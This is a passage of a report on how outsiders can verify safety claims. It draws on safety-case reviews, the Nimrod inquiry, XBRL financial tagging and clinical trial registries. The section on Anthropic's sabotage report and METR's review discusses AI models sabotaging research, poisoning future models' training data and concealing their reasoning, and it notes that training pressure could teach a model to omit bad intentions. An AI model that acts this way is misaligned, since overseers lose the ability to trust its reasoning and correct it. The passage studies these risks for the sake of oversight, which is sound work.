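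A claim without evidence is the easiest fault to see. If nothing in the case for M supports the claim about the testers' effort, the diagram has a box with nothing beneath it. Gaps in the inference take more thought to find. For instance, the tasks might only involve finding weaknesses in software, while the conclusion is about attacks, which also require exploiting those weaknesses. Or the scores might come from an earlier version of M.

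To find an unstated assumption, the reviewer looks for circumstances in which every claim is true but the conclusion is false. SCSC gives the example of a driver travelling at 80 mph, who seems to be breaking the speed limit until someone mentions that the road is private. In M's case, a non-expert might combine the model with ordinary hacking tools that the testers didn't provide.

If the developer had given M a second set of tasks, on which it beat the apprentices, and left out the result, the diagram would still look complete, because every claim would still have its evidence. SCSC insists that a good case can't be selective, but it accepts that noticing omissions takes extensive knowledge of the field. A misreported score is equally hard to see in the diagram, because a box looks the same whether the number it cites is right or wrong. The audit should catch wrong numbers when the reviewer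 opens the cited records to check that they exist and support the claims. An outsider who has only the published argument can't check those records.

### Reviews of real safety cases

Reviewers also miss faults in the written argument itself. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, two members of the team independently read three industrial safety cases, or parts of them, and marked faulty reasoning. The cases covered a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, a radioactive waste repository in Switzerland, and a unified system of European air traffic control.

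| Safety case | Marked by reviewer A | Marked by reviewer B | Distinct fallacies | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft spacing | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste repository | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Unified air traffic control | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

Only 8 of the 45 fallacies were found by both reviewers. They later agreed that one of A's three marks on the repository was a mistake. The count overstates their disagreement in the aircraft spacing case, because A stopped marking a faulty inference after its first few appearances while B marked it every time. But each also found two passages of misleading language in that case, with no overlap. A third reader would probably have found more fallacies.

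Some of the faults were substantial. In the aircraft spacing case, three of the four statements supporting the claim that the flight crew training design was valid were only that someone had specified parts of the training. In the air traffic case, the claim that the whole airspace would be safe was based only on the safety of each region, and the argument did not cover what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

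Greenwell and colleagues used these results and five general lists of fallacies to compile a list of 33 for reviewers to look for. They left out deceptive arguments because they assumed that safety cases don't contain wilful attempts to deceive. That may be reasonable for engineers checking a colleague's work, but it seriously limits the list's use to outsiders checking a company with a product to sell. The team planned controlled trials to test whether the list made reviewers more accurate. Without such a trial, the study shows that fallacies are common and reviewers inconsistent, but not how many faults a typical reviewer misses.

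There is even less evidence that diagrams help. SCSC expects them to improve understanding and the quality of debate, and an empty space under a box is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. But some people find diagrams hard to read. Holloway's *Safety Case Notations* proposed five text formats for them, and Heavner and Holloway (2017) later described two, one of them based on tables. These are designs rather than tests of what reviewers find. Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015) reported an experiment on whether the choice of notation influences the argument's structure, but not on whether it helps reviewers find more of the argument's faults.

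### The Nimrod Review

Hobbs was concerned with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The best-known example in this field is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributes the fire to fuel that leaked onto an exposed hot pipe.

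The judge Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review of 2009. Engineers had completed a safety case for the fleet the year before the accident. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found the safety case "riddled with errors". He concluded that competent work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft, in passages reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

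Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people preparing the case therefore treated it as paperwork. At *Piper 25*, a 2013 conference for the oil and gas industry, he described the result as "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe".

An AI company faces a similar temptation when it writes a safety case for a model it already wants to release. It can easily treat the lack of catastrophes from earlier models as evidence that the new one is safe, as happened with the Nimrod's 30 years of flying. Requiring reasons for a conclusion does little to counter this unless someone also has the job of looking for reasons against it. Britain's Military Aviation Authority now devotes a chapter of its safety case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, to common pitfalls, including those of the Nimrod case.

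One disaster doesn't show that safety cases are harmful in general. In a review of Leveson's critique of safety cases, Wilkinson wrote that experienced practitioners know about these problems and that established systems such as Britain's have mostly dealt with them. But he conceded that there is no rigorous evidence on whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and it is hard to prove that a document prevented one. Sujan et al. (2016) likewise cite studies that found little evidence that safety cases are effective as a tool for regulators.

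### Anthropic's sabotage report and METR's review

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presents an argument about sabotage, meaning models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the argument together with two reviews, one by its staff and one by METR.

Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4 made the general claims that the model was unreliable at very complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company then went through nine ways sabotage might happen, such as poisoning the training data of future models. This was close enough to a safety case for METR to grade each claim on the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis and whether METR agreed.

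METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low and agreed about all nine routes to sabotage, but it only "mostly" agreed with the claims about hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. Anthropic had argued that a model with a deceptive motive would need to work out a strategy without writing it down, which seemed beyond Opus 4. METR answered that training might make concealment instinctive, in which case the model wouldn't need a written plan. Anthropic had also cited the model's weakness against manipulative prompts as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans. METR rejected this evidence as largely irrelevant, because a capable model can be easy to manipulate.

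A careful reader of the public report could have made most of these objections. METR also saw an unredacted version, a draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of autonomy. It sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm, including that the company had shared everything it knew that was essential to judging the model's dangerous autonomous abilities. As with the explicit denials in STREAM, a company with something to hide could not stay silent without raising suspicion.

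The list led to a correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to omit them, which would undermine the claim that it can't hide its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR could not have discovered this from the logic of the argument, and even with private access it depended on Anthropic to investigate and report its findings.

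METR compared both versions and confirmed that the redactions were small, that the public report marked each of them, and that they fitted the reasons Anthropic gave. It had much less evidence for checking the company's answers to its list. METR arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers, but had completed only one interview by publication. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power used for Opus 4 exceeded that used for earlier models. Those estimates were among the few redacted details that METR considered material to its assessment.

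The review process also led to more changes than the published review shows. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. Anthropic had the right to check the review for confidential information but did not alter it.

Anthropic and METR continued the practice in 2026. METR (2026) reviewed the February 11 and March 3 versions of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. The full review mentions written answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR published an original and an updated review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. Both times it expected the final public report to match the later draft in content, though perhaps not in wording, and promised another review if any changes affected its opinion. Readers relying on METR's agreement therefore need to check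 which version it covers.

METR itself wrote the assessment in its risk report on four companies, with access to their most capable internal models. This gives the companies less control over which argument the reviewer considers, though they still supply much of the evidence.

### Software and language models as reviewers

Software can already check the structure of a GSN diagram. GSN forbids loops, so a program can detect a claim that indirectly supports itself, and it can list claims with nothing beneath them. Judging the content of the argument is harder. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) wanted to automate that too, because manual review requires expensive expertise.

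In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The models produced 960 reviews, using four review criteria, three styles of instruction and five repetitions. In the case for a medical infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that nothing supported the claim that the pump would avoid giving too much of a drug. Gemini reported the same fault in the claim about giving too little, which did have evidence. The two claims had the same label, and Gemini apparently confused them.

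The models' average ratings were similar, but their individual ratings agreed hardly more than they would by chance. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the scores ranged from -0.16 to 0.15. All four models are now out of date, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes with labels. The models also criticised references to outside documents that Yu and colleagues had been unable to give them, and a better model couldn't check those documents either. When Claude Mythos 5 found omissions in Anthropic's September card, it could search the company's internal channels.

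*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025), surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments and found that only eight tested whether the method worked. In one test, a model looked for objections to 58 statements in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and fully matched more than half of the objections that people had written. However, the examples in such tests came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models may have been repeating what they had read. The examples were also small academic ones, far simpler than a real safety case.

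Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet shown that the method works. They also worry that people may do less of the necessary thinking when they supervise a model's review. They suggest comparing the models with a cheaper alternative, giving human reviewers a checklist of common objections. Research has continued since then. *Defeater Cards* (2026) covers how to describe and manage objections, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers how to grade the objections that models write.

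## Tagged data and automatic checks: XBRL and its counterparts in AI

Software struggles to review a safety argument partly because it has to work out what the author meant. Company accounts largely avoid this problem. In 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies listed in the US, began requiring them to label the figures in their financial statements using eXtensible Business Reporting Language (XBRL). The labels let a program find a company's debts or profits without interpreting the text around them. The requirement later spread to other disclosures. Of the 55 types of filing covered by the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2026), 43 must now contain at least some machine-readable data.

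### How a company tags its accounts

The XBRL schema, called a taxonomy, works like a dictionary of accounting terms, with an entry for each item a company might report, such as operating income or inventory. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes US accounting standards, approves the standard entries. To tag a figure, an accountant finds the matching entry and attaches its label.

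The label alone isn't enough, because a figure for assets could belong to any company in any year. The accountant therefore adds a context, which identifies the company and the date or period, and a unit. For an imaginary company named Alder, the tagged figure for total assets might look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Printed text | Total assets (in millions): 500 |
| Tag | Assets |
| Company | Alder's SEC identification number |
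| Date | December 31, 2025 |
| Unit | US dollars |
| Value | 500,000,000 |

Companies get the context wrong. XBRL International's *SEC staff flag dating woes* quotes SEC staff describing companies that copied dates from the previous filing or put the wrong year on last year's figures. With such errors, software would read the amount correctly but assign it to the wrong period.

The taxonomy also contains calculation relations, which specify the items that add up to each total. It labels amounts as debits or credits so that a program can determine whether to add or subtract them.

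Next, software checks the draft against validation rules. Some rules come from the regulator's filing manual, while others detect likely mistakes with particular tags. XBRL International's *The basics of digital reporting quality* explains that anyone who has the second kind can run them on a report. A committee of XBRL US, the American consortium for the standard, publishes such rules for free and had 135 automated checks by January 2024. One flags negative numbers in fields that can only be positive or zero.

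The company then files the report with the SEC, whose system runs its own checks, and the public can download the data for free. Companies originally tagged a separate copy of their accounts. Under rules from 2018, they now put the tags inside the document that people read, where readers can click on a figure to see its definition, period and unit.

### False accounts that add up

In accounting, a company's assets equal its liabilities (what it owes) plus its equity (what is left for the owners). Suppose Alder has assets of $500 million, liabilities of $300 million and equity of $200 million. The table shows the results when a program checks these correct figures and three wrong versions, in millions of dollars.

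| Version | Assets | Liabilities | Equity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 300 | 200 | Pass |
| Typing error | 500 | 300 | 20 | Fail |
| Invented sale | 550 | 300 | 250 | Pass |
| Hidden loan | 420 | 220 | 200 | Pass |

In the third version, Alder claims that a customer owes it $50 million for goods it never sold. The supposed debt counts as an asset and, ignoring tax, the false sale adds the same amount to Alder's profit and therefore to its equity. In the last version, Alder leaves out an $80 million loan and the equipment it bought with the money. The rule detects neither the false claim nor the omission, because in each case both sides change by the same amount.

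Companies used to be able to keep large debts off their balance sheets legally. Operating leases, for example, appeared only in the notes to the accounts. Singh (2018), in *Data and Technology*, describes how Calcbench, a financial data company, used those notes to estimate the lease liabilities of more than 1,500 companies. Calcbench found about $586 billion that the companies would not have to put on their balance sheets until December 2018. Tagging made these liabilities much easier to find, but only because accounting rules already required companies to disclose the leases.

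Tags can also show that information that seems to be missing was disclosed elsewhere. Pfizer's accounts for the third quarter of 2017 had no separate note on debt, but Singh describes how a search for tags linked to the accounting rules on debt found the information in a note on financial instruments. A reader working from a list of headings might have marked it as missing.

### Tags that only one company uses

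If no standard tag fits, a company can create its own, called an extension tag. *Corporate Financial Misconduct and Accounting Reporting Complexity*, by Liu, Haislip and colleagues, gives the example of "DigitalAssetsNetNonCurrent", which only companies holding cryptocurrency use. By contrast, almost every company in the paper's sample used the standard tag for operating income.

Extensions let companies report items the taxonomy has no tag for, but they make comparison harder. A program that collects inventory figures from 500 retailers will miss any that invented its own inventory tag. According to Singh, some users reported that about 20% of data elements were extensions, each of which someone had to interpret by hand. A company could also use an extension to keep an embarrassing figure out of automatic comparisons while still disclosing it.

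The EU limits this damage by requiring companies to anchor extensions, which means linking them to the closest standard entry. A program with no definition for "DigitalAssetsNetNonCurrent" could then at least classify it as a kind of asset. Singh wanted the SEC to adopt the same requirement.

The two systems also differ in whether auditors must check the tags. In the US, auditors examine the accounts, but Liu and colleagues point out that no rule requires an independent audit of the tagging. In the EU, under 2020 guidance from the European Commission, auditors must give an opinion on whether a listed company's accounts comply with the electronic format, including its tagging rules. An auditor who approves the tags confirms that the number labelled "Assets" is the company's figure for assets. The ordinary audit covers whether the company owns those assets.

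### Errors in the tags

*Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) examined the first round of tagged filings by some 400 large companies. In a quarter of the filings, at least one amount differed from the sum of its components.

The main cause was confusion about debits and credits. Suppose Alder has revenue of $100 million and costs of $60 million, and its printed accounts show the costs in brackets, as a negative number. Under the XBRL relation, software already subtracts costs, so the accountant should enter 60. If they enter −60, the software subtracts a negative number and calculates a profit of $160 million instead of $40 million.

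The printed accounts can be correct even when a tag is wrong, and in 2010 errors affected only about 1% of tags. But people who use the data through software are unlikely to notice an error. NC State University's *Accuracy Essential to XBRL Financial Filing Program* reported this warning, just as the requirement was coming into force, from researchers who had compared voluntary XBRL filings with ordinary annual reports.

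Validation rules seem to have reduced errors in XBRL filings. XBRL US found 64% fewer of the errors covered by its first set of rules in the first quarter of 2016 than a year earlier, with a fall of 70% for the largest companies and 60% for smaller ones. CFA Institute's *SEC Filers’ Errors in XBRL Format Dropped 64%* (2016) also reports that the rules covered more than 1.9 million data points in that quarter. CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, belongs to the committee that wrote the rules.

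There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement may reflect practice. A company that runs the rules before filing will also do better on those rules, whatever happens to its other errors. *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*, a later, undated article from XBRL International, reports the committee's figure that 34% of recent SEC filings had at least one error. Many of these errors were minor, and companies could have caught them before filing by using the free rules.

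### Who benefits from machine-readable accounts

Tagging makes some research faster. Singh describes an accounting newsletter that collected seven data points from each of 500 companies to study profits kept abroad. Two analysts needed about 80 hours to find the numbers and type them into a spreadsheet. With XBRL, one person could do the work in a day.

The SEC hoped that cheaper data would also help small investors catch up with large institutions. Its 2026 report cites research suggesting that XBRL reduced the advantages of insiders and local investors, but also includes contrary evidence. In the year after the requirement began, the gap between buying and selling prices widened around the annual reports of companies using XBRL, compared with similar companies that weren't yet using it. Dealers tend to widen this gap when they fear that the other party to a trade knows more than they do.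 Trading also fell, especially small trades.

A likely reason is that large investors already had the software and staff to use the new data. The effects may have weakened in later years, but the early experience is relevant to AI. If developers published machine-readable system cards, specialist evaluators would probably benefit long before ordinary customers did.

### Does tagging make companies more honest?

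Tagging can make suspicious accounts easier to find without making them less common. It could reduce manipulation if companies feared detection, but it could also push them towards methods that are harder to detect. Studies have found signs of both.

The broadest evidence comes from *Impact of XBRL adoption on financial reporting quality* (Tawiah and Borgi, 2022), which used data from 98 countries between 2005 and 2018 and found that XBRL adoption was associated with better financial reporting, especially in developing countries. The association remained after controls for differences between countries and years. However, the study counted a country as an adopter if it required XBRL from any industry or class of company, so a country that required it only from banks counted the same as one that required it from every listed company. Governments that introduce XBRL may also be improving their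 accounting rules and supervision in other ways, and the effects of those changes are difficult to separate statistically from the effect of XBRL.

*Does XBRL adoption eliminate misclassification of income statement items?* (Sanad, 2023) found the opposite in the United Arab Emirates. It looked for ordinary costs that non-financial companies listed in Dubai and Abu Dhabi had put in the wrong category from 2012 to 2019. Suppose Alder has revenue of $100 million, ordinary costs of $70 million and a one-off cost of $10 million. Its final profit is $20 million, but investors may pay more attention to the $30 million it earned before the one-off cost. If Alder relabels $8 million of wages as part of the one-off cost, that figure rises to $38 million. The final profit is still $20 million, and every sum in the accounts is still correct.

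Sanad found that companies were more likely to do this after XBRL. These results come from one country over eight years, so other changes in its markets may have contributed. They are compatible with earlier research by Kim and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite as evidence that XBRL reduced manipulation through accounting estimates. Companies may have given up that method because it had become riskier and switched to one that passes the automatic checks.

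Companies might also respond by using fewer tags. Liu and colleagues tested this with 7,687 annual observations of US companies from 2016 to 2021. They estimated the likelihood of misconduct using Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many natural collections begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. A company whose figures depart further from this pattern gets a higher score. Companies with higher scores used fewer tags, and the relation was stronger after the tags moved into the readable document.

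The difference is small. The published coefficients imply that an increase of one standard deviation in the score goes with about 3% fewer tags, or roughly 12 fewer in a typical filing of 400. The score is also an uncertain sign of misconduct, because honestly reported figures depart from Benford's pattern by chance, and they depart further when there are fewer of them. If the score is the average gap across the nine digits, as is usual, its expected value is about 0.023 for 100 honestly reported figures and about 0.012 for 400. The sample average was 0.027. A company with simple accounts could therefore have both a higher score and fewer tags without any misconduct.

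Liu and colleagues controlled for company size and the number of business segments, but not for the number of figures behind each score. But they got a similar result with the Beneish M-Score, another measure of manipulation, so chance is probably not the whole explanation. They suggest that regulators could reduce fraud by requiring a minimum number of tags. That seems premature, because a company can meet the minimum by tagging harmless details and still omit the important one.

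### How the SEC looks for suspect earnings

The clearest benefit has been to investigators. Stock analysts publish forecasts of a company's earnings per share, and a company about to fall a cent short may be tempted to adjust an estimate in its accounts to meet the forecast. A single adjustment like this is easy to miss. According to the SEC's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2024), machine-readable data let enforcement staff review thousands of companies for signs of this and other misconduct. Over four years, the work led to charges against six companies and several individuals over practices that made earnings appear to have met or exceeded forecasts. The legal blogger Dunshee (2023) notes in *XBRL* that the SEC's tools can flag possible manipulation even when the amounts are small.

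According to the SEC's 2026 report, staff also used machine-readable data in an investigation of cybersecurity disclosures that led to charges against four companies in October 2024. They used it too in the investigation behind a 2023 action, where tags made it easier to see how figures had changed between periods.

SEC staff say that without machine-readable data the alleged violations would have been "significantly more difficult to detect". Neither report gives the number of innocent companies the software flagged or the number of manipulators it missed, so an outsider can't judge its accuracy. Staff also credit traditional investigative tools. The software flagged certain companies for a closer look, and investigators then had to establish what had happened.

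Some automatic checks settle a question completely. The SEC charges companies a fee for registering shares and now requires them to tag the figures used to calculate it, so in many cases its system can check whether the fee is correct. Automatic checks can't fully verify earnings, because earnings depend on facts outside the filing, such as whether a customer really bought the goods.

### Formats for AI

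Tagging still helps language models, even though they can read ordinary prose. Lugo reports in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* that researchers tested AI on 5,000 annual reports from 2014 to 2023 and found an error rate of 9.19% with XBRL, much lower than with plain text or ordinary web pages. Newer models may do better with all three formats, but a tag also records the company's own statement of what a number means, so the reader doesn't have to rely on a model's interpretation.

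The cost of tagging is unlikely to be a serious obstacle for a large AI developer. In a 2018 survey of 1,032 smaller listed companies, cited by the SEC, the median cost of paying someone else to prepare and file XBRL was $2,500 a year. Designing a good schema for AI would be much harder than filling it in.

Parts of an AI counterpart to XBRL already exist. On Hugging Face, developers can begin a model card with a block of fields for the licence, language, training datasets and the model they started from. Users can search by these fields, for example to find models whose developers say they trained on a particular dataset. Developers can leave many of the fields empty, so a search may miss some of these models.

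Croissant is a format for describing datasets, launched in 2024 by the industry consortium MLCommons. A Croissant file describes a dataset's files and their contents, and can include a hash for each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. Software can use the hash to check that a downloaded file is the one described. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, which host datasets, supported the format at launch. Croissant is much less useful to outsiders when the training data are private, because they have no file to compare with the hash.

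Software bills of materials list a program's components so users can check whether any have known flaws. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023 and 2024. Developers can use these published standards now, but filling in the AI fields is up to each developer or its customers. Many open-source testing tools save test results in structured files, but developers don't all use the same format, so Reuel and colleagues had to convert the results they collected.

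Nothing comparable covers a whole system card. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) observe that most cards are PDFs or web pages and that very few have a schema other software can use, and they propose one. Software would fill in many of the fields while the developer was building the system, check the result against the schema, sign it and produce a version for people to read. Customers could then write their own rules, such as one that blocks installation of a system if its card lists a hazard but not the developer's response to it.

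In an invented example, users trick a health chatbot into giving dangerous advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The developer gives the hazard a number, strengthens the safeguards and publishes a new version of the card with the change recorded. A customer could see at once which version contains the fix.

A rule like this could easily reward omission, because a developer that lists a hazard it hasn't yet dealt with would fail, but would pass if it left the hazard out. Sidhpurwala and colleagues also let developers decide how much to disclose beyond the essential components, and assign their own hazard numbers until a central body exists. They admit that this could lead to confusion and overlapping numbers. The signature would show who issued the card and whether anyone had altered it since, but not whether the card was accurate when it was signed.

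*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to document AI systems under the EU's AI Act, based on a draft of the law. A one-page summary in nine sections would cover topics including the system's intended use, data, risks and the people involved. A machine-readable version would hold more detail. The paper's example is Proctify, an imaginary tool that watches students through a webcam during online exams. Its developer has found that it may be less accurate for students with darker skin and raises more false alarms for students who wear glasses. The listed remedies include a more representative dataset.

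Software could check that the file lists a remedy for each risk to students' rights, which would help an official with hundreds of files to review. But it couldn't determine whether the dataset was representative. Golpayegani and colleagues say that formal logic helps to ensure that the information is "complete, correct, and verifiable". Logic can show that the entries are consistent with the rules, a much weaker sense of "correct" than most readers would assume.

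The evidence for AI Cards is also preliminary. In a survey of 23 students of data protection and law, some of whom held senior jobs, the design scored 66.3 out of 100 for usability. Four saw no value in it for communicating with the public. Golpayegani and colleagues asked what people thought of the cards but did not test whether the cards helped anyone find an omission or a false claim.

### Checking whether a test score is possible

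A few simple rules could already catch errors in AI test results. Suppose a developer reports 59% on a test with 33 questions, each marked right or wrong. A single run can't produce that score, because 19 correct answers would be 57.6% and 20 would be 60.6%. The score is hypothetical, but Anthropic's 2025 card included a private test of this length.

The score could still be an average of several runs. Over five runs the model would give 165 answers, and getting 97 right would give a score of 58.8%, which rounds to 59%. The program therefore can't apply the rule unless the card has fields for the number of questions and the number of runs.

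| Runs | Total answers | Can the score be 59%? | Possible whole-number scores from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | No | 34 of 101 |
| 2 | 66 | Yes, with 39 correct | 67 of 101 |
| 3 | 99 | Yes, with 58 correct | 100 of 101 |
| 5 | 165 | Yes, with 97 or 98 correct | 101 of 101 |

The rule would catch about two-thirds of randomly invented whole-number scores with one run, but none with five, because every whole-number percentage is then possible. Reporting scores to one decimal place makes the rule useful again. Five runs can produce 58.8% or 59.4%, but nothing in between, so 59.0% would be an error. Psychologists use the same reasoning, called the GRIM test, to check averages in published papers.

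A developer might report an impossible score without meaning to deceive, because it dropped a faulty question, gave partial credit or copied the number from the wrong row. The schema would need fields for dropped questions and partial credit, or the program would raise false alarms. The check would also miss a false score that is mathematically possible, such as 60.6%.

Similar rules could cover other numbers on the card. If a test has separate scores for chemistry and biology, the overall score can't be higher than both. The reported error should also fit the number of questions. For one run of 33 unrelated questions with a score near 60%, the standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 33, or about 8.5 percentage points. A developer that reported an error of one point might be measuring only how much the score varied between runs, and leaving out the uncertainty from using so few questions.

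If the developer published the mark for every question, a program could recalculate the score, much as the SEC's system recalculates a fee. Someone would still have to confirm that the marks came from the model in question.

### What accounting has that AI lacks

A percentage point on a test has no fixed meaning, unlike a dollar of debt, which means the same thing in Alder's accounts as in anyone else's. A field labelled "virology score, per cent" would accept either of the very different results that OpenAI's o3 got on two versions of the same test. A useful taxonomy would need separate entries for the test version, the answer format and the help the model received. Somebody would have to update it as developers replaced tests that had become too easy.

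Private tests would make comparison harder. Like extension tags, each is used by only one developer, and some of the most important evidence about dangerous abilities comes from them. Anchoring could help a little. If a developer linked its private test to a standard entry such as "knowledge of biological weapons", readers would at least know that it had tested for this, though they still couldn't compare its score with another company's.

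AI also has few relations that must hold between numbers. One is that the number of operations used to train a standard language model is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. In 2024 Meta reported 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens and 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model, and the formula gives 3.79 × 10²⁵. But the formula needs adjusting for models that use only some of their parameters at a time, and many developers keep all three numbers secret. A developer that publishes them could also make up two of the numbers and calculate the third to match.

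Lying consistently is harder in financial accounts than in AI test results, because one year's closing balance is the next year's opening balance. If Alder invents a sale, it later has to explain why the customer never paid. A developer that reports a false test score usually faces no such problem, because it will test its next model afresh and may well use a different test.

Finally, financial accounts describe a company with an identification number on a particular date. What a system card describes is less clear when safeguards can pass a request to a different model, as they did with Claude Fable 5.1. A hash could identify the weights, but a result may also depend on the safeguards, instructions and tools, all of which a developer can change after release. For the context field to work as it does in XBRL, the developer would have to record the whole configuration used in each test and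 say whether customers get the same one.

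## Registering tests before the results are known

Checklists and validation rules cannot reveal a test that the developer ran but never mentioned. To detect such an omission, an outsider needs a record of the planned tests made before anyone knew the results. Medicine has the longest experience with such records, because drug companies and academic researchers also have reasons to publish good results and leave bad ones unpublished.

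### How a trial registry works

The US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, is a public database that opened in 2000. By July 2024 it covered more than 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025). The paper gives the perspective of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the US.

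The team running a trial creates a registry entry with details such as the sponsor, the treatment, the planned number of patients, the dates and the outcomes. An outcome is something the trial measures at a stated time, such as blood pressure after 12 weeks. Most trials have one or two primary outcomes, which are the main test of the treatment, and a longer list of secondary ones. The team can update the entry later, but the registry dates and keeps every version, and anyone can read them.

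US law requires registration of certain drug and device trials within 21 days of the first patient's enrolment, and summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains. Sponsors can get more time in some cases, such as when they are seeking approval for a new product. The results go into the registry itself, so a sponsor can't blame a missing result on journal rejections.

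To check a published paper, an outsider finds the last version of the registry entry from before the trial began, lists its outcomes and looks for each one in the paper and its appendices. Some may be missing or have moved from primary to secondary, and the paper may include outcomes that weren't in the entry. The outsider then checks whether the paper reports these changes. CONSORT, the main guideline for reporting trials, allows a team to change outcomes after the trial starts if the paper reports and explains the changes.

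Suppose a team testing a drug registers pain at 12 weeks as its primary outcome, finds that the drug made no difference, and publishes a paper about pain at four weeks, when patients on the drug did better. Every number in the paper may be correct, so readers can discover the switch only by checking the registry entry. If the team publishes nothing, the entry will still show a completion date and no results.

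Swapping outcomes makes chance findings look like successes. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference on any one outcome. With 12 independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Outcomes in the same trial are usually related, which lowers the figure somewhat, but a team that chooses its outcomes after seeing the results will still find an apparent effect from a useless drug more than 5% of the time.

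### What COMPare found in five journals

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked every trial that five leading medical journals published between October 19 and November 30, 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol (its detailed plan) if a version from before the trial was public, and otherwise with the registry entry. At least three people checked each trial, and the checking took between one and seven hours per trial.

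Of the 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that broke the CONSORT guideline. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as new. Thirteen trials left out at least one primary outcome completely.

| Journal | Trials | Trials with discrepancies | Primary outcomes correct | Secondary outcomes correct | Undeclared outcomes per trial | Letters published |
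|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annals of Internal Medicine | 5 | 5 | 44% | 31% | 6.4 | 5 |
| BMJ | 3 | 2 | 25% | 72% | 8.3 | 2 |
| JAMA | 13 | 11 | 82% | 70% | 4.1 | 0 |
| The Lancet | 24 | 20 | 71% | 65% | 8.0 | 16 |
| New England Journal of Medicine | 22 | 20 | 96% | 47% | 2.9 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 58 | 76% | 55% | 5.4 | 23 |

The last column shows what happened to the letters that Goldacre and colleagues sent to the journals, one for each trial with discrepancies. All five journals were listed as CONSORT endorsers, and the letters were factual. The median delay for published letters was 99 days. The Lancet took 150 days on average, by which time many of the paper's readers had presumably stopped following the trial.

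The New England Journal replied that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT". It and JAMA also said that they lacked the space to print every outcome, but Goldacre and colleagues pointed out that the papers included hundreds of unplanned outcomes. JAMA considered inaccurate registry entries a matter for the people who run the registries. The New England Journal said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which can take up to seven hours.

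The editors of Annals wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because researchers sometimes discover that their original plan was poor. CONSORT already allows researchers to change the plan, as long as they declare the change. The editors also preferred protocols to registry entries, which they considered often vague or out of date. But none of the journal's five trials had a public pre-trial protocol. One paper listed its protocol as available on request, but when Goldacre and colleagues asked for it, the drug company Gilead told them it was confidential. Annals then corrected the paper's data-sharing statement.

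The New England Journal also sent journalists a list of six supposed errors in COMPare's assessment of a hepatitis C trial. One concerned a test for the virus four weeks after treatment, which COMPare had marked as missing. The editors pointed to a "week 4" result in the paper, but that was from the fourth week of a 12-week treatment. Goldacre and colleagues concluded that the journal was wrong on all six points. They were judging a dispute about their own work, but had published their coding sheets for every trial so others could check. Feedback from the teams they criticised revealed two coding errors among 756 discrepancies.

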